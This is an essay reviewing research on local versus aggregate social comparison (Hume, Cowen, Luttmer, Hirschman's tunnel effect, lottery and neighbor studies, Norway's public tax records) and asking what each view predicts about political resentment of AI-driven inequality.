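# Local social comparison and the politics of AI-driven economic divergence

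## The claim that envy is local

Social comparison is the habit of judging one's own income, abilities or standing against other people's. Economists have written about it since at least 1899, when Thorstein Veblen published his account of spending for status, and sociologists and psychologists have also studied it extensively. Most of that work concerns well-being, such as whether people become less content when someone else gets a raise and they do not. The political question of whom people resent when others pull far ahead, and what they then want from government, is less settled.

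Artificial intelligence has revived the question. The Washington Post, in *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026), reported mounting evidence that AI is helping the richest people and cities to pull further ahead. AI-driven economic divergence is the widening of gaps between people, firms or places because of AI. Resentment of it could arise in three ways. People may compare themselves with those they know or resemble, such as neighbors, colleagues, relatives and old classmates (local comparison). They may compare themselves with the whole country, or with its richest people (aggregate comparison). Or they may be angry mainly about a lost job or a higher rent or power bill, with little comparison involved (material grievance).

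In December 2010, Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wrote that "envy is usually local." The line comes from his essay for the magazine The American Interest, dated early 2011, which he quoted in *The inequality that matters*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He thought that, at least in the United States, people feel little resentment toward billionaires or financiers, even corrupt ones. They resent the man down the hall who got a bigger raise, or the brother-in-law whose beer costs three dollars a case more than theirs. In March 2011 remarks that appear in The Dish's *Keeping Up With The Joneses (But Not The Bloombergs)*, he said the people who count in such comparisons are neighbors, friends, relatives, co-workers and high school classmates, and that Michael Bloomberg counts only for other billionaires.

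Cowen concluded from this that income inequality matters less for "immediate political stability" than it seems to (quoted in Boudreaux 2011, *Cowen on Income Differences*). He did object to some top incomes, chiefly in finance, where traders collect steady profits by betting against big market moves and leave taxpayers to cover part of the losses when a big move comes. That objection is about who bears the risk and doesn't depend on envy.

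Hume argued in *Of malice and envy*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that closeness provokes envy and a great disproportion does not. A common soldier, he wrote, "bears no such envy to his general as to his sergeant or corporal," and a successful author meets more jealousy among near-equals than among hacks. Hume reasoned that people judge their own fortune mostly by contrast, so another person's happiness makes their own look smaller. But the contrast works only between things the mind already links, and a vast gap breaks the link. Similar merit is not enough by itself to provoke envy, since a poet seldom envies a philosopher, or a poet of another country or century. Hume also observed that people can envy inferiors who are catching up.

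Cowen and Hume mean somewhat different things by "near". For Hume it is mostly resemblance in rank, trade, nation or age, while for Cowen it is mostly acquaintance. An engineer in Ohio might well envy a stranger in California with the same degree and ten times the pay, which Hume would count as local envy and Cowen hardly would. Cowen later added visibility. Seliger, in *How the politics of envy (or "income inequality") work*, quotes him saying that Americans hide their great wealth well, unlike Singaporeans or South Koreans, and that McLean, one of the richest towns in Virginia, looks like a dump from its main street. Seliger adds that he regularly walked past Rupert Murdoch's reputed penthouse in New York but never got near Bill Gates's house when he lived around Seattle. If envy is local only because people don't know about wealth farther away, then whatever spreads that information will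 spread envy too. Norway and California had in effect already tested this possibility by making incomes public.

Neither man offered data. The political blog Mahablog (2010) replied to Cowen within days that people get worked up about inequality only when they think it is hurting them.

### Why AI gives the claim new weight

Cowen was writing about hedge funds, but in December 2025 the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described much larger gaps. *Capital in the 22nd Century* begins from Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates indefinitely unless governments redistribute it, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there are too few workers to use them, and labor gains value when hammers are plentiful, so accumulation by the rich pushed down the return on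 capital and pushed up wages, which limited inequality. Full automation would remove that limit, since robots that need no workers stay useful however many there are, and the share of income that goes to their owners would climb toward 100%.

Ownership is already far more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel use the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. For American incomes before redistribution it is 0.42, for wealth 0.75, and for shares in public companies probably well over 0.9. The wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of those shares, and the bottom half own 1%. If everybody in an automated economy saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. But the rich save more and can invest in private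 firms that ordinary savers cannot, so the gap would keep growing. Trammell and Patel see a steep, global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, replied in January 2026 in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He doubts the scenario, partly because machines that can do everything should leave everyone well supplied, and partly because he cannot imagine such machines still obeying the property law of 2025. He thinks the remaining problem is comparison. Growing up in small-town Wisconsin, he was only vaguely aware that rich people existed, and his first flight, at about ten, gave him status because many of his friends had never flown. "That was the comparison set that mattered to me," he writes. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets. In a footnote, he applies the point to the fortunes that Trammell and Patel imagine.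 He argues that owners who left for other galaxies would do the rest of humanity a favor, because people would not see their wealth and so would not think about it.

Thompson therefore accepts Cowen's claim that envy is local but rejects the reassurance Cowen drew from it. If online feeds have made billionaires as familiar as a brother-in-law, envy can remain local and still be directed at billionaires. Thompson's evidence, though, is one person's childhood and a general impression of Instagram.

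### Reference groups and relative deprivation

The older literature calls Thompson's comparison set a reference group, meaning the people against whom someone judges their own income or standing. Relative income is a person's income measured against that group's. Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than one is entitled to, judged by what the group has. The British sociologist W. G. Runciman defined it more strictly in 1966, in a passage that Yitzhaki (1979) quotes in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*. By his definition, a person is relatively deprived of something when they lack it, want it, see someone else with it (or remember having it or expect to have it themselves), and think it feasible that they should have it.

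Envy also stays local for a reason separate from Hume's, because people envy gains they can imagine having themselves. A nurse can easily picture herself with the raise her colleague got, but few nurses picture themselves as the founder of an AI company. By the same logic, distant wealth provokes more envy in a culture where everyone is told they could have been the founder.

Runciman used the idea to explain why unequal societies are so calm. Rose (2006) recounts in *Social Comparisons and Social Order* that Runciman's British survey of the early 1960s found that people compared themselves with others in similar situations and so never saw the full range of incomes. Few at the bottom thought that others were doing better than they were. Research in the 1970s found the same. Two decades before Thompson, Rose considered whether television and the internet had widened the comparison, but he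 was not convinced that they had. Britons did want more. In a 2003 survey, half of the households with incomes above £50,000 a year said they could not afford everything they really needed. But Rose doubted that celebrities make anyone feel deprived, and thought they seemed to feed aspiration instead.

Yitzhaki put Runciman's definition into mathematical form. He measured a person's deprivation at income y as D(y) = ∫ (1 − F(z)) dz, with z running from y up to the highest income in the group, where F(z) is the share of people with incomes of z or less. This is the average amount by which other people's incomes exceed one's own, counting zero for everyone poorer. Averaged over the whole group, it equals the mean income times the Gini coefficient. If the United States were a single reference group with a mean income of $90,000, average deprivation would be $37,800 at today's Gini of 0.42 and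 $85,500 at Trammell and Patel's 0.95. In this measure, an extra dollar for a billionaire counts as much as an extra dollar for a richer family next door. Hume and Cowen deny that envy works this way. Yitzhaki knew that Runciman's groups were narrower than society, but assumed a single group for simplicity.

Runciman also distinguished between feeling deprived as an individual compared with another person and feeling deprived as a member of a group compared with another group, as described in *Doubling down on deprivation* (Osborne, 2013). A warehouse worker who envies no one he knows may still believe that people like him are getting a bad deal from people who own software companies.

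### A formula and a worked example

Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008), in *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, give the standard way to write comparison into a person's well-being. Leaving out health, hours and the like, it is U = β₁ ln(y) + β₂ ln(y/r), where y is the household's own income and r is the income of its reference group. The β₁ term is what money buys, and the β₂ term is the status that comes from having more than others. Collecting terms and dividing by β₁ + β₂, which only changes the scale, gives

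U = ln(y) − γ ln(r), with γ = β₂ / (β₁ + β₂).

The comparison coefficient γ measures how strongly others' income lowers a person's well-being when their own income stays fixed. At γ = 0 nobody cares what others earn, while at γ = 1 only relative income matters, so doubling every income makes nobody happier. Clark and colleagues use this kind of comparison to explain why average reported happiness in the United States showed essentially no trend between 1973 and 2004, although income per head almost doubled.

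If a household's income stays at $60,000 while its reference income rises from r₀ to r₁, the household feels as if its pay had fallen by the fraction 1 − (r₀/r₁)^γ. This example uses γ = 0.5 for illustration. Economists have estimated the actual value from American and Dutch surveys.

Suppose the household compares itself with the national mean, and AI fortunes raise that mean from $90,000 to $108,000. The household's loss is equivalent to a pay cut of 1 − (90/108)^0.5, or 8.7%, which is about $5,200. Suppose instead that it compares itself with ten local households with a mean income of $60,000, and one of them gains $600,000, perhaps by selling shares in an AI company. The local mean doubles to $120,000, and the loss is equivalent to a pay cut of 1 − (60/120)^0.5, or 29%, which is about $17,600. If the household compares itself with the local median and all ten started on $60,000, it loses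 nothing, because the other nine incomes are unchanged.

Raising the mean by $18,000 across some 130 million American households takes about $2.3 trillion a year, yet it hurts this household less than one neighbor's $600,000 windfall, which illustrates Cowen's point. But political effects add up across people, and the national rise affects every household while the windfall affects only nine. At the same γ, local windfalls would do more total harm only if more than about a quarter of all households had such a neighbor. Cowen would answer that γ is close to zero for a national mean that nobody sees, which is an empirical question. The local effect also depends on whom people compare themselves with. If they treat the lucky neighbor as an exception and keep comparing themselves with the typical household on the street, they feel no loss.

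### The tunnel effect

The formula also assumes that a neighbor's gain always hurts. Hirschman and Rothschild (1973), in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development*, argue that for a while it can please instead. Hirschman imagines a driver stuck in the left lane of a two-lane tunnel when the right lane starts to move. The driver cheers up because he expects his turn to come soon. If only the right lane keeps moving, he suspects foul play and eventually becomes furious enough to cross the double line. The tunnel effect is the early pleasure people take in others' gains while those gains seem to promise their own.

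Hirschman argues that people know little about their own prospects, so they take the advance of a few relatives, neighbors or acquaintances as good news about their own future, and this hope outweighs their envy. In the formula, γ is negative as long as the hope lasts. He points to a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, where nearly half of the residents said that their own situation had worsened over five years. Most still said that industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and they pointed to the jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found.

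He suggests that the same thing explains the finding that gave relative deprivation its name. In a 1944 survey, American soldiers in the Air Corps, where promotion was common, were more frustrated about promotion than those in the Military Police, where it was rare. Hirschman guesses that a survey earlier in the war would have found the airmen happier than the military police, because the airmen still expected to rise, but nobody can now check this.

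The tunnel effect depends on the people left behind seeing the winners as people like themselves. If the gains go to one ethnic group, one region or foreigners, the others conclude almost from the start that somebody is exploiting them. The effect lasts if they attribute success to luck, which they may have next, but ends if they attribute it to favoritism. It can fade without any particular event marking the change, so rulers get no warning and mistake the calm for consent. Timothy Taylor's *Remembering Albert Hirschman's Tunnel Effect* (Conversable Economist, 2018) offers his "unscientific sense" that the United States went through this cycle, tolerating new fortunes during the dot-com boom of the 1990s and souring on them in the 2000s after Chinese imports, opioids and the Great Recession. For AI, the conditions matter more than the history. A former classmate's job at an AI company is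 good news to people who think such companies might hire them, but an insult to people who think they no longer have a chance.

### Envy and fairness

In *Why We All Care About Inequality (But Are Loath to Admit It)*, Branko Milanovic disagrees with economists, who often attribute concern about inequality to envy. Martin Feldstein had asked what could be wrong with giving every economist at a conference $1,000, which raises inequality and harms nobody. In Milanovic's version, he gets $20,000 and everyone else gets between 25 and 75 cents. All of them are richer, yet he expects many to leave the coins or throw them away, because the split offends their sense of justice and of their own worth. People behave similarly in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Players overwhelmingly refuse offers below about 30%.

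Milanovic's examples all involve peers, so a sense of justice may begin as locally as envy does. He describes economists in the World Bank's local offices who are delighted with their pay until they learn what an identical economist earns at headquarters in Washington. But envy is about the gap itself, and any loss to the winner relieves it, whereas a good explanation of how the gap arose can remove a sense of unfairness without narrowing the gap.

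Omary (2026), in *Why Humans Care More About Rank Than Riches*, notes that Bernie Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and other politicians attacked the concentration of wealth when Elon Musk became the first trillionaire that summer, but almost nobody commented when his fortune fell from a peak of $1.4 trillion to $850 billion. Omary takes this as a sign that the quarrel is about status. It looks more like evidence against that view, since rivals for status ought to have enjoyed the fall. The silence fits better with a complaint about taxes or power, although a few politicians are poor evidence for what voters feel.

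Power is another separate worry. In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz asks why it should matter that one man has a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns the Andromeda galaxy. He grants one good answer, that enough wealth soon becomes power. A person who feels no envy and has no complaint about how the money was made can still object to someone being able to buy an election.

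### What each explanation predicts

| | Who is angry | Where | At whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local comparison | People whose neighbors, colleagues or relatives have gained from AI while they have not | Workplaces, towns and families that contain both winners and non-winners | The winners they know |
| Aggregate comparison | People who feel that they, or people like them, are falling behind the country or its richest | Everywhere, and most of all where people follow national news and online feeds | Billionaires, AI companies and the politicians close to them |
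| Material grievance | People who have lost a job or pay more for rent or power | Wherever the loss falls, whether or not anyone nearby is rich | Whoever seems to have caused the loss: an employer, a developer, a utility |

People can't vote against the relatives and colleagues they envy, and Cowen inferred that such envy doesn't threaten the political order. Connolly (2026) starts from the same psychology but is much more worried about it. In *How Human Nature Can Both Sustain and Combat Economic Inequality*, Connolly argues that comparing themselves with neighbors, colleagues and family blunts people's reaction to inequality, and that elites take advantage of this. On either account, large AI fortunes should provoke less revolt than their size suggests.

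Much of the commentary of 2026 assumes aggregate comparison. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, a post on the blog precariatmusings, quotes the writer Jasmine Sun, who in April described a populism that sees AI as forced on an unwilling public by out-of-touch billionaires and does not much care whether the tools are useful. The blog's own view is milder: people see AI as speeding up a familiar inequality. Wooldridge (2026), in *AI Is the greatest grievance machine ever*, expects anti-AI grievance to reshape global politics more than anything else in the coming years. It could do so through any of the three routes, but they call for different remedies, since taxing billionaires does nothing for someone who resents a colleague and capping power bills does nothing for someone who resents billionaires.

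The remedies matter for public legitimacy, which is the public's acceptance, even among those who lose out, that a technology or the rules and bodies governing it have a right to operate. Legitimacy requires more than silence, though not enthusiasm, because people may tolerate an arrangement they think unjust only because they see no way to change it. Rose describes a 1980s British study in which researchers repeatedly found this attitude, which they called "informed fatalism." A government that saw only the lack of protest could mistake it for consent, as Hirschman's rulers do.

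The three explanations are hard to tell apart because one event can set off all of them. A neighbor who grows rich from AI shares makes others on the street feel poorer by comparison, and he may also bid up their rents, which is a material loss. Clark and colleagues note that others' incomes can matter through prices, and they set this effect aside to study comparison alone. Outside a model, the useful cases involve only one of these effects, such as a colleague's raise that costs nobody else money, or a power bill that rises in a county where no one has become rich.

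## Richer neighbors and happiness in America and the Netherlands

Hume and Cowen argued from everyday observation. Economists have since tested the claim with surveys, comparing people who have the same income but live among richer or poorer neighbors. The best-known of these studies is Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2004), published as a journal article in 2005. Luttmer was responding to Martin Feldstein, whose case for ignoring higher top incomes fails if there are "spiteful egalitarians," people who feel worse when the rich get richer. Luttmer thought only data could settle whether such people exist.

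### Luttmer's survey test

Luttmer used the National Survey of Families and Households, whose interviewers questioned the same roughly 10,000 Americans in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. They asked people how things were these days, all things together, on a scale from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy). His main sample was people who had a spouse or partner at both interviews, and he averaged the two partners' answers.

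Luttmer defines a respondent's neighbors as the working-age people in the same census district, which has about 150,000 inhabitants on average. He predicted their earnings rather than using the actual figures, because a well-run town might both raise wages and make people happier. He took each district's mix of industries and occupations from the 1990 census and assigned every worker the average pay for that kind of job outside the respondent's state. A district full of engineers therefore counts as high-earning regardless of its actual wages. When he used actual 1989 earnings as a check, the estimated neighbor effect was slightly larger.

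He then estimated

Happiness = a · ln(neighbors' earnings) + b · ln(own income) + controls.

The controls include home value, renting, working hours, unemployment, age, race, education, household size and religion. A negative *a* means people are less happy where others earn more, and the comparison coefficient γ is −a/b.

With no controls, *a* is −0.20 and *b* is 0.20, so γ is 1 and only relative income matters. With the full set, *a* is −0.21 and *b* falls to 0.12. Taken literally, that gives a γ of 1.7, which would mean that growth shared by everybody makes everybody less happy. But *b* is too low, because people misreport their incomes and the controls for home value and renting absorb some of the effect of income. Luttmer therefore dropped those two controls and used only the part of a couple's income that their occupations and industries predict, which gives an *a* of −0.28, a *b* of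 0.37 and a γ of about 0.76. On that estimate, a raise for everyone still makes people happier, but only about a quarter as much as the same raise for one person alone. All these effects are small. Doubling a couple's own income adds about a quarter of a point on the seven-point scale.

Luttmer tested whether the result might arise because cheerful people prefer poorer districts. Comparing each person's answers across the two interviews, which removes the effect of permanent temperament, hardly changed the estimate (−0.23), but it became imprecise and was significant only at the 10% level. Comparing only districts in the same state at the same time gave −0.19, and dropping everyone who had moved to another district gave −0.20. The strictest test combined two of these checks, following people who stayed put while their neighbors' earnings changed. It is also the closest to the case of a street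 where somebody's AI shares have just soared. It gave +0.21 with a standard error of 1.42, which is compatible with a large effect in either direction. Luttmer therefore has good evidence that people in richer districts are less happy than similar people in poorer ones, but almost none about what happens when a district grows rich around them.

Areas with high earnings also have high prices, which could explain some of the effect. Luttmer replaced the couple's own income and home value with the national pay for their kinds of work, which doesn't depend on local prices. The neighbor effect remained but shrank by about 40%, to −0.12. He also noted that higher housing prices should make renters less happy and owners happier, yet the two groups reacted about equally to richer neighbors.

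People in rich places also worried more often about paying their bills and argued more with their partners about money. These answers depend less on personal standards than ratings of happiness do, which makes it less likely that people in rich places merely use the word "happy" more strictly. Their health and their average score on a depression scale were no worse.

Richer neighbors lowered happiness more than twice as much among people who socialized with a neighbor at least once a month (−0.31) as among those who did so less often (−0.12). How often people saw relatives, coworkers or friends from elsewhere made no significant difference. People also seemed to react to neighbors with the same level of education and hardly at all to the rest, although that estimate is rough. These results fit Cowen's emphasis on acquaintance and, more tentatively, Hume's on similarity.

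Still, a district of 150,000 people is much larger than what most people would call a neighborhood. It holds some 60,000 households, so an extra $600,000 for one of them would raise the average household income by only $10. Raising an average of $90,000 by 10% would take 900 households each receiving that much. If Luttmer's γ of 0.76 applied, everyone else would then feel as if they had taken a 7% pay cut. But it may not apply, because he measured typical pay by occupation and had no district where a few hundred people had suddenly become rich.

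### ZIP codes and metropolitan areas

Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2016), in *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives*, repeated the exercise with far more people and two sizes of neighborhood. They used Gallup telephone interviews from 2011 and 2012, in which 456,719 Americans placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best possible). They matched the answers to the median income of each respondent's ZIP code (about 7,500 people) and metropolitan area (about 850,000).

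With their own income held fixed, people rated their lives higher in richer ZIP codes and lower in richer metropolitan areas. Compared with the gain from the same percentage rise in one's own income, the gain from a richer ZIP code was about a fifth as large, and the loss from a richer metropolitan area was about half as large. In people's reports of how happy they had felt the day before, the metropolitan loss offset the entire gain from own income, much as in Luttmer's simplest estimate.

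Ifcher and colleagues explain this with a model in which neighbors' income reaches a person by four channels. Let person A's well-being be V, which depends on A's own income, on local public goods (PG), on the cost of living (CL), on A's expected future income (E), and directly on the neighbors' income Y_B. A rise in Y_B then changes V by

dV/dY_B = (∂V/∂PG)(∂PG/∂Y_B) + (∂V/∂CL)(∂CL/∂Y_B) + (∂V/∂E)(∂E/∂Y_B) + ∂V/∂Y_B.

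The public-goods term is positive, because richer neighbors bring better schools, parks and safety. The cost-of-living term is negative. The expectations term can go either way. Neighbors' success may lead people to expect their own (Hirschman's tunnel effect), or to believe that the neighbors are taking good jobs from a fixed supply. The last term, the direct effect, is negative if people envy their neighbors and positive if they are glad for them. Cowen meant only the direct effect, but a survey that finds people less happy among richer neighbors measures the sum of all these terms.

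To separate the channels, the researchers added a proxy for each as a control. For public goods, they used how other people in the same area rated their lives and their city. With this control, the ZIP-code gain disappeared, which suggests that good surroundings had produced it, and the metropolitan loss grew. Controlling for median rents instead made the metropolitan loss disappear. Controlling for expectations, measured by where people thought they would stand on the ladder in five years, made no difference. With all the proxies included, neither ZIP-code income nor metropolitan income had a significant effect on life ratings, so either people made no direct comparison, or envy and goodwill canceled out.

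If that is right, much of what looked like envy was a material grievance about rent. I would not go quite so far, because rents are high largely because people nearby earn a lot, and holding rents fixed may therefore remove some of the effect of comparison along with the effect of cost. There is also conflicting evidence: Luttmer's 2005 article found the penalty even after controlling for housing prices, as Ifcher and colleagues acknowledge. His price test cut the effect by 40%, which seems a fair guide to how much of it is cost of living.

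The exception was people with below-median incomes in below-median ZIP codes, whose median household income was $18,000. They were less satisfied when their ZIP code was richer and more satisfied when their metropolitan area was richer. The negative local association remained after all the proxy variables were added. Ifcher and colleagues suggest that these people may feel more alienated from the community around them and may depend more on what the wider region provides. The study's clearest sign of local envy comes from poor people comparing themselves with people only slightly better off.

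The effect of richer neighbors turns negative again at the scale of next-door neighbors. In *Where the Streets Have a Name*, Brodeur and Fleche (2013) analyzed a federal health survey of about 1.75 million respondents and also found that people were more satisfied in richer ZIP codes and less satisfied in richer counties. They then used a survey by the city of Somerville, Massachusetts, which recorded addresses, and found that residents were less happy when their next-door neighbors were richer. The incomes of people elsewhere in Somerville made no significant difference. Next-door neighbors share the same schools and police, so public goods cannot differ much between them, but they can see what each other buys. Although it comes from one small city, this result is the closest in these surveys to Cowen's example of the beer-buying brother-in-law.

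γ therefore has no single value, even within one country:

| Study and measure | Area | Approximate γ |
|---|---|---|
| Luttmer, happiness | District of 150,000 | 0.76 |
| Ifcher and colleagues, life rating | Metropolitan area of 850,000 | 0.5, or 0 with rents held fixed |
| Ifcher and colleagues, happiness yesterday | Metropolitan area of 850,000 | 1 |
| Brodeur and Fleche, life satisfaction | County | 0.25 |
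| Ifcher and colleagues, life rating | ZIP code of 7,500 | −0.2, or 0 with public goods held fixed |
| Brodeur and Fleche, life satisfaction | ZIP code | −0.25 |

Ifcher and colleagues also cite the American Moving to Opportunity experiment. In the 1990s, the program offered vouchers by lottery to families in public or subsidized housing, and some of the vouchers could be used only in low-poverty neighborhoods. Fifteen years later, the families who received vouchers earned no more than the others but rated their lives significantly higher. If living among better-off people mainly made the poor miserable, these families should have rated their lives lower.

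### Whom people say they compare themselves with

All these studies assume that people compare themselves with those who live nearby. A few researchers have asked people whom they compare themselves with. *Who Compares to Whom?* (Clark and Senik, 2009) used a survey of about 19,000 working people in 18 European countries in 2006 and 2007. When asked whose income they would be most likely to compare their own with, 36% chose colleagues, 15% friends, 6% family members and 7% others, while 36% said they didn't compare. "Neighbors" was not an option, though anyone who thought of them could have chosen "others."

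In the survey behind the USC Schaeffer Center's *Who are the Joneses?*, Americans were much more likely to compare their incomes with those of family, friends, coworkers and people their own age than with those of people on their street, in their town, in the country or in the world. But whom people compare themselves with may depend on how they live. Clark and Senik cite a survey of Chinese households in which two-thirds named people in their own village as their main comparison group. In a village, neighbors may well be relatives and workmates too.

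Europeans who thought it more important to compare themselves with others were less happy and wanted more redistribution of income. Each additional point of importance on a 0-to-6 scale went with about a tenth of a point less happiness on a 0-to-10 scale. Poorer people cared more about comparison than richer people did. These findings don't show whether comparison makes people unhappy, since unhappy people may seek out comparisons.

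People who compared their incomes with colleagues' were happier than those who compared with friends'. Clark and Senik suspect a version of the tunnel effect, since people can learn about their own prospects from a colleague's raise but usually not from a friend's. In earlier work that supports this explanation, Senik found that Americans between 1974 and 2000 were happier when others in their occupation earned more, with a stronger effect among the young. Ifcher and colleagues speculate that the financial crisis and stagnant middle-class incomes later made Americans less optimistic about their prospects.

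The European survey also offers some evidence on Ben Thompson's claim that Instagram has widened the circle of comparison. People without internet access attached less importance to comparing incomes. People who watched more than an hour of television on weekdays attached more importance to it, and were especially likely to compare themselves with "others." These are only correlations, from before smartphones were common, but they fit Thompson's claim better than Rose's doubt that the media had changed much.

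What people say about comparison may still be a poor guide to what affects them. For *Life Satisfaction and Relative Income*, Mayraz, Wagner and Schupp (2009) added questions to a 2008 pretest of the German Socio-Economic Panel, asking people how their income compared with that of various groups and how important each comparison was to them. About two-thirds called comparison with neighbors completely unimportant, and people rated comparison with others in their profession most important. But the importance they gave a comparison did not predict how closely their life satisfaction tracked their income relative to that group.

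In the German data, the least local comparison had the strongest link to life satisfaction. Men who thought they earned more than other men in general were more satisfied with their lives, even with their actual income held fixed. The link was somewhat weaker for comparisons with men in the same profession and with coworkers, and close to zero for neighbors. When the researchers considered several groups at once, men seemed if anything happier with richer neighbors, though that result was not significant at the 5% level. Among women, none of the comparisons had a significant effect. The regressions covered only 228 men and 216 women. Satisfied men may also overestimate their rank, though Mayraz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none.

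Kudrna (2023), in *Reference Groups and Relative Effects on Well‐Being*, tried to settle which comparison group to use by building more than 300 measures of other people's income, wealth, education and unemployment. She ran nearly 800 models on over 30,000 British and American adults. That many tests will produce some false positives, so she used a method from genetics, ranking the results by how unlikely they were to arise by chance and keeping only those that passed a very strict cutoff.

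Averages for a whole American state or English local authority did not reliably predict how people rated their lives. Among Americans, the only comparison group that did was people of similar age in the same state. Respondents rated their lives lower when more of these people had high incomes or when more had no job. In the English sample, where everyone was 50 or older, the most consistent predictors were a person's rank in wealth and where they placed themselves in society on a ladder of money, education and jobs. English respondents rated their lives higher, though, when others in their own wealth group had more.

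Kudrna's significance cutoff for the American data looks ten times too strict. She divided 0.05 by 216 tests, which gives 0.00023, but the paper prints 0.000023. Some real American links may have been missed as a result. The English ladder has a different weakness, because someone who is unhappy for other reasons may place themselves low on any ladder.

### When a neighbor wins the lottery

A lottery makes some neighbors richer at random and leaves the schools and the view unchanged, so researchers can use it to separate the effect of a neighbor's wealth from everything else that comes with living near wealthy people. Survey comparisons can't fully do this. A lottery win is also the closest match to sudden wealth from AI shares, although it doesn't imply that the winner's work has become more valuable than one's own.

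*The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008) studies the Dutch Postcode Lottery. Each week the lottery draws a postcode, which covers 19 households on average, and ticket holders who live there win cash and a new BMW. According to the paper, about a third of the households in a typical winning postcode receive a windfall worth around eight months' income, and their neighbors get nothing. The neighbors also know that they would have won if they had bought a ticket, which meets Runciman's condition of feasibility.

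People whose neighbors had won the lottery spent more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, both of which neighbors can see. In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors*, a later version of the study, Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2010) found that non-players who lived next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than other non-players. Most people who won a BMW sold it.

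Six months after the draw, however, neighbors of winners were no less happy than other people, and the winners were no happier either. If a prize worth eight months' income did not change the winners' answers, the same question was unlikely to detect a weaker effect on their neighbors, so the result is weak evidence about γ or against Luttmer's finding. A one-off prize is also much smaller than a permanent difference in income, and any envy could have faded within six months.

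The Canadian evidence concerns debt. Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2020), in *Peers' Income and Financial Distress*, used the random size of lottery prizes to study winners' neighbors. They found that the more one person won, the more the neighbors borrowed and the more of them later went bankrupt. Their 2016 draft, *Does Inequality Cause Financial Distress?*, estimated 2.4% more bankruptcies for each extra C$1,000 of prize money, in neighborhoods of 13 households on average. Few households go bankrupt in any year, so a 2.4% increase means few additional bankruptcies, and the estimate may not hold for a prize as large as C$1 million.

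The draft also found that after bigger wins nearby, bankrupt neighbors had more in houses, cars and motorcycles but no more in cash or pensions. This suggests that they were keeping up appearances, since a general appetite for spending or saving would not be limited to things the neighbors can see. Neighbors also put more money into speculative investments such as stocks, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Bloomberg News report.

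The lotteries may help explain why envy of neighbors is hard to find in happiness surveys. A family that borrows to buy a car like the one next door may feel no worse until the debt comes due. It then has a material grievance that began as a comparison with the neighbors, but in an interview about politics it would probably talk about interest rates or the bank and not mention them.

### What "local" can mean

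Cowen argued that envy requires acquaintance, and later added that it requires visibility too. The lottery studies support him at the scale of 13 to 19 households, and so does the Somerville survey. Beyond that range, where people live is better evidence of their schools, safety and rents than of envy. But Luttmer found that sociable neighbors react more strongly, which suggests that some acquaintances matter across a wider area.

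Surveys that look beyond the street give more support to Hume's idea of nearness as resemblance. The groups that matter in them share an age, an education or a profession. In a laboratory experiment by Michael McBride, which Ifcher and colleagues describe, people played a coin-matching game against a computer. Each player had a randomly assigned chance of success, and then rated how happy they were with their own results. Other players' success made them less happy only when those players had the same chance of winning.

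People can compare themselves with similar people who live far away. An engineer in Ohio can envy a stranger in California, and the German men seemed to compare themselves with men in general. When the comparison group is that broad, local comparison differs from aggregate comparison only in the feeling that the others are people like oneself. A former classmate with $3 million in AI shares probably evokes that feeling, wherever he lives.

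This makes local envy hard to detect by counting AI fortunes in each county and checking whether nearby voters are angry. The results would mix any envy with the effects of higher rents and better-funded schools, and they would miss the engineer in Ohio. Researchers need a setting in which people learn what their peers earn and nothing else changes.

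## Norway's public tax records and California's published salaries

Norway unintentionally came close to providing that setting. Norwegians have had the right to see one another's tax information since the 19th century, but they had to consult the lists at the city hall or local tax office until the lists went online in 2001. According to The Local's *In Norway, everyone’s tax info is just a click away* (2017), anyone could then look up the earnings, wealth and tax payments of a boss, a colleague or the country's leader. People could suddenly know much more about each other, though the change didn't alter anyone's income, rent or local school.

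### Looking up other people in Norway

Perez-Truglia (2020), in *The Effects of Income Transparency on Well-Being*, treated the change as an experiment on the whole country. If people care about relative income, easy access to the lists should widen the happiness gap between rich and poor, because richer people would be pleased to discover how many others are behind them and poorer people upset to discover how many are ahead. Using surveys from 1985 to 2013, he found that after 2001 the gap in happiness grew by 29% and the gap in life satisfaction by 21%.

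Something else could have widened the gap in the early 2000s, so Perez-Truglia compared people with better and worse internet access, since those without a connection could not easily use the lists. The gap widened more among people with better access. This strengthens the case that the lists were responsible, but the internet also brought people much that was unrelated to tax and could have had the same effect.

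A wider happiness gap doesn't show whether poorer Norwegians became less happy or richer ones happier, because average happiness also drifts from year to year for unrelated reasons. Norwegians could also see what others earned and knew that others could see their own incomes. Norwegian media reported that children teased classmates over their parents' high or low incomes. Some of the effect may therefore come from shame or pride at being seen, which people can feel without looking anybody up.

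National surveys can't show whom unhappy people were comparing themselves with, but search records give better evidence. Reck, Slemrod and Vattø (2022), in *Public disclosure of tax information*, analyzed about a million searches from 2014 and 2015. Most searchers looked up people similar to themselves. About a quarter of the searches were between people the researchers could identify as sharing a household or workplace, which leaves out most friends, neighbors and old classmates. Young people on low incomes also looked up older, successful people and celebrities.

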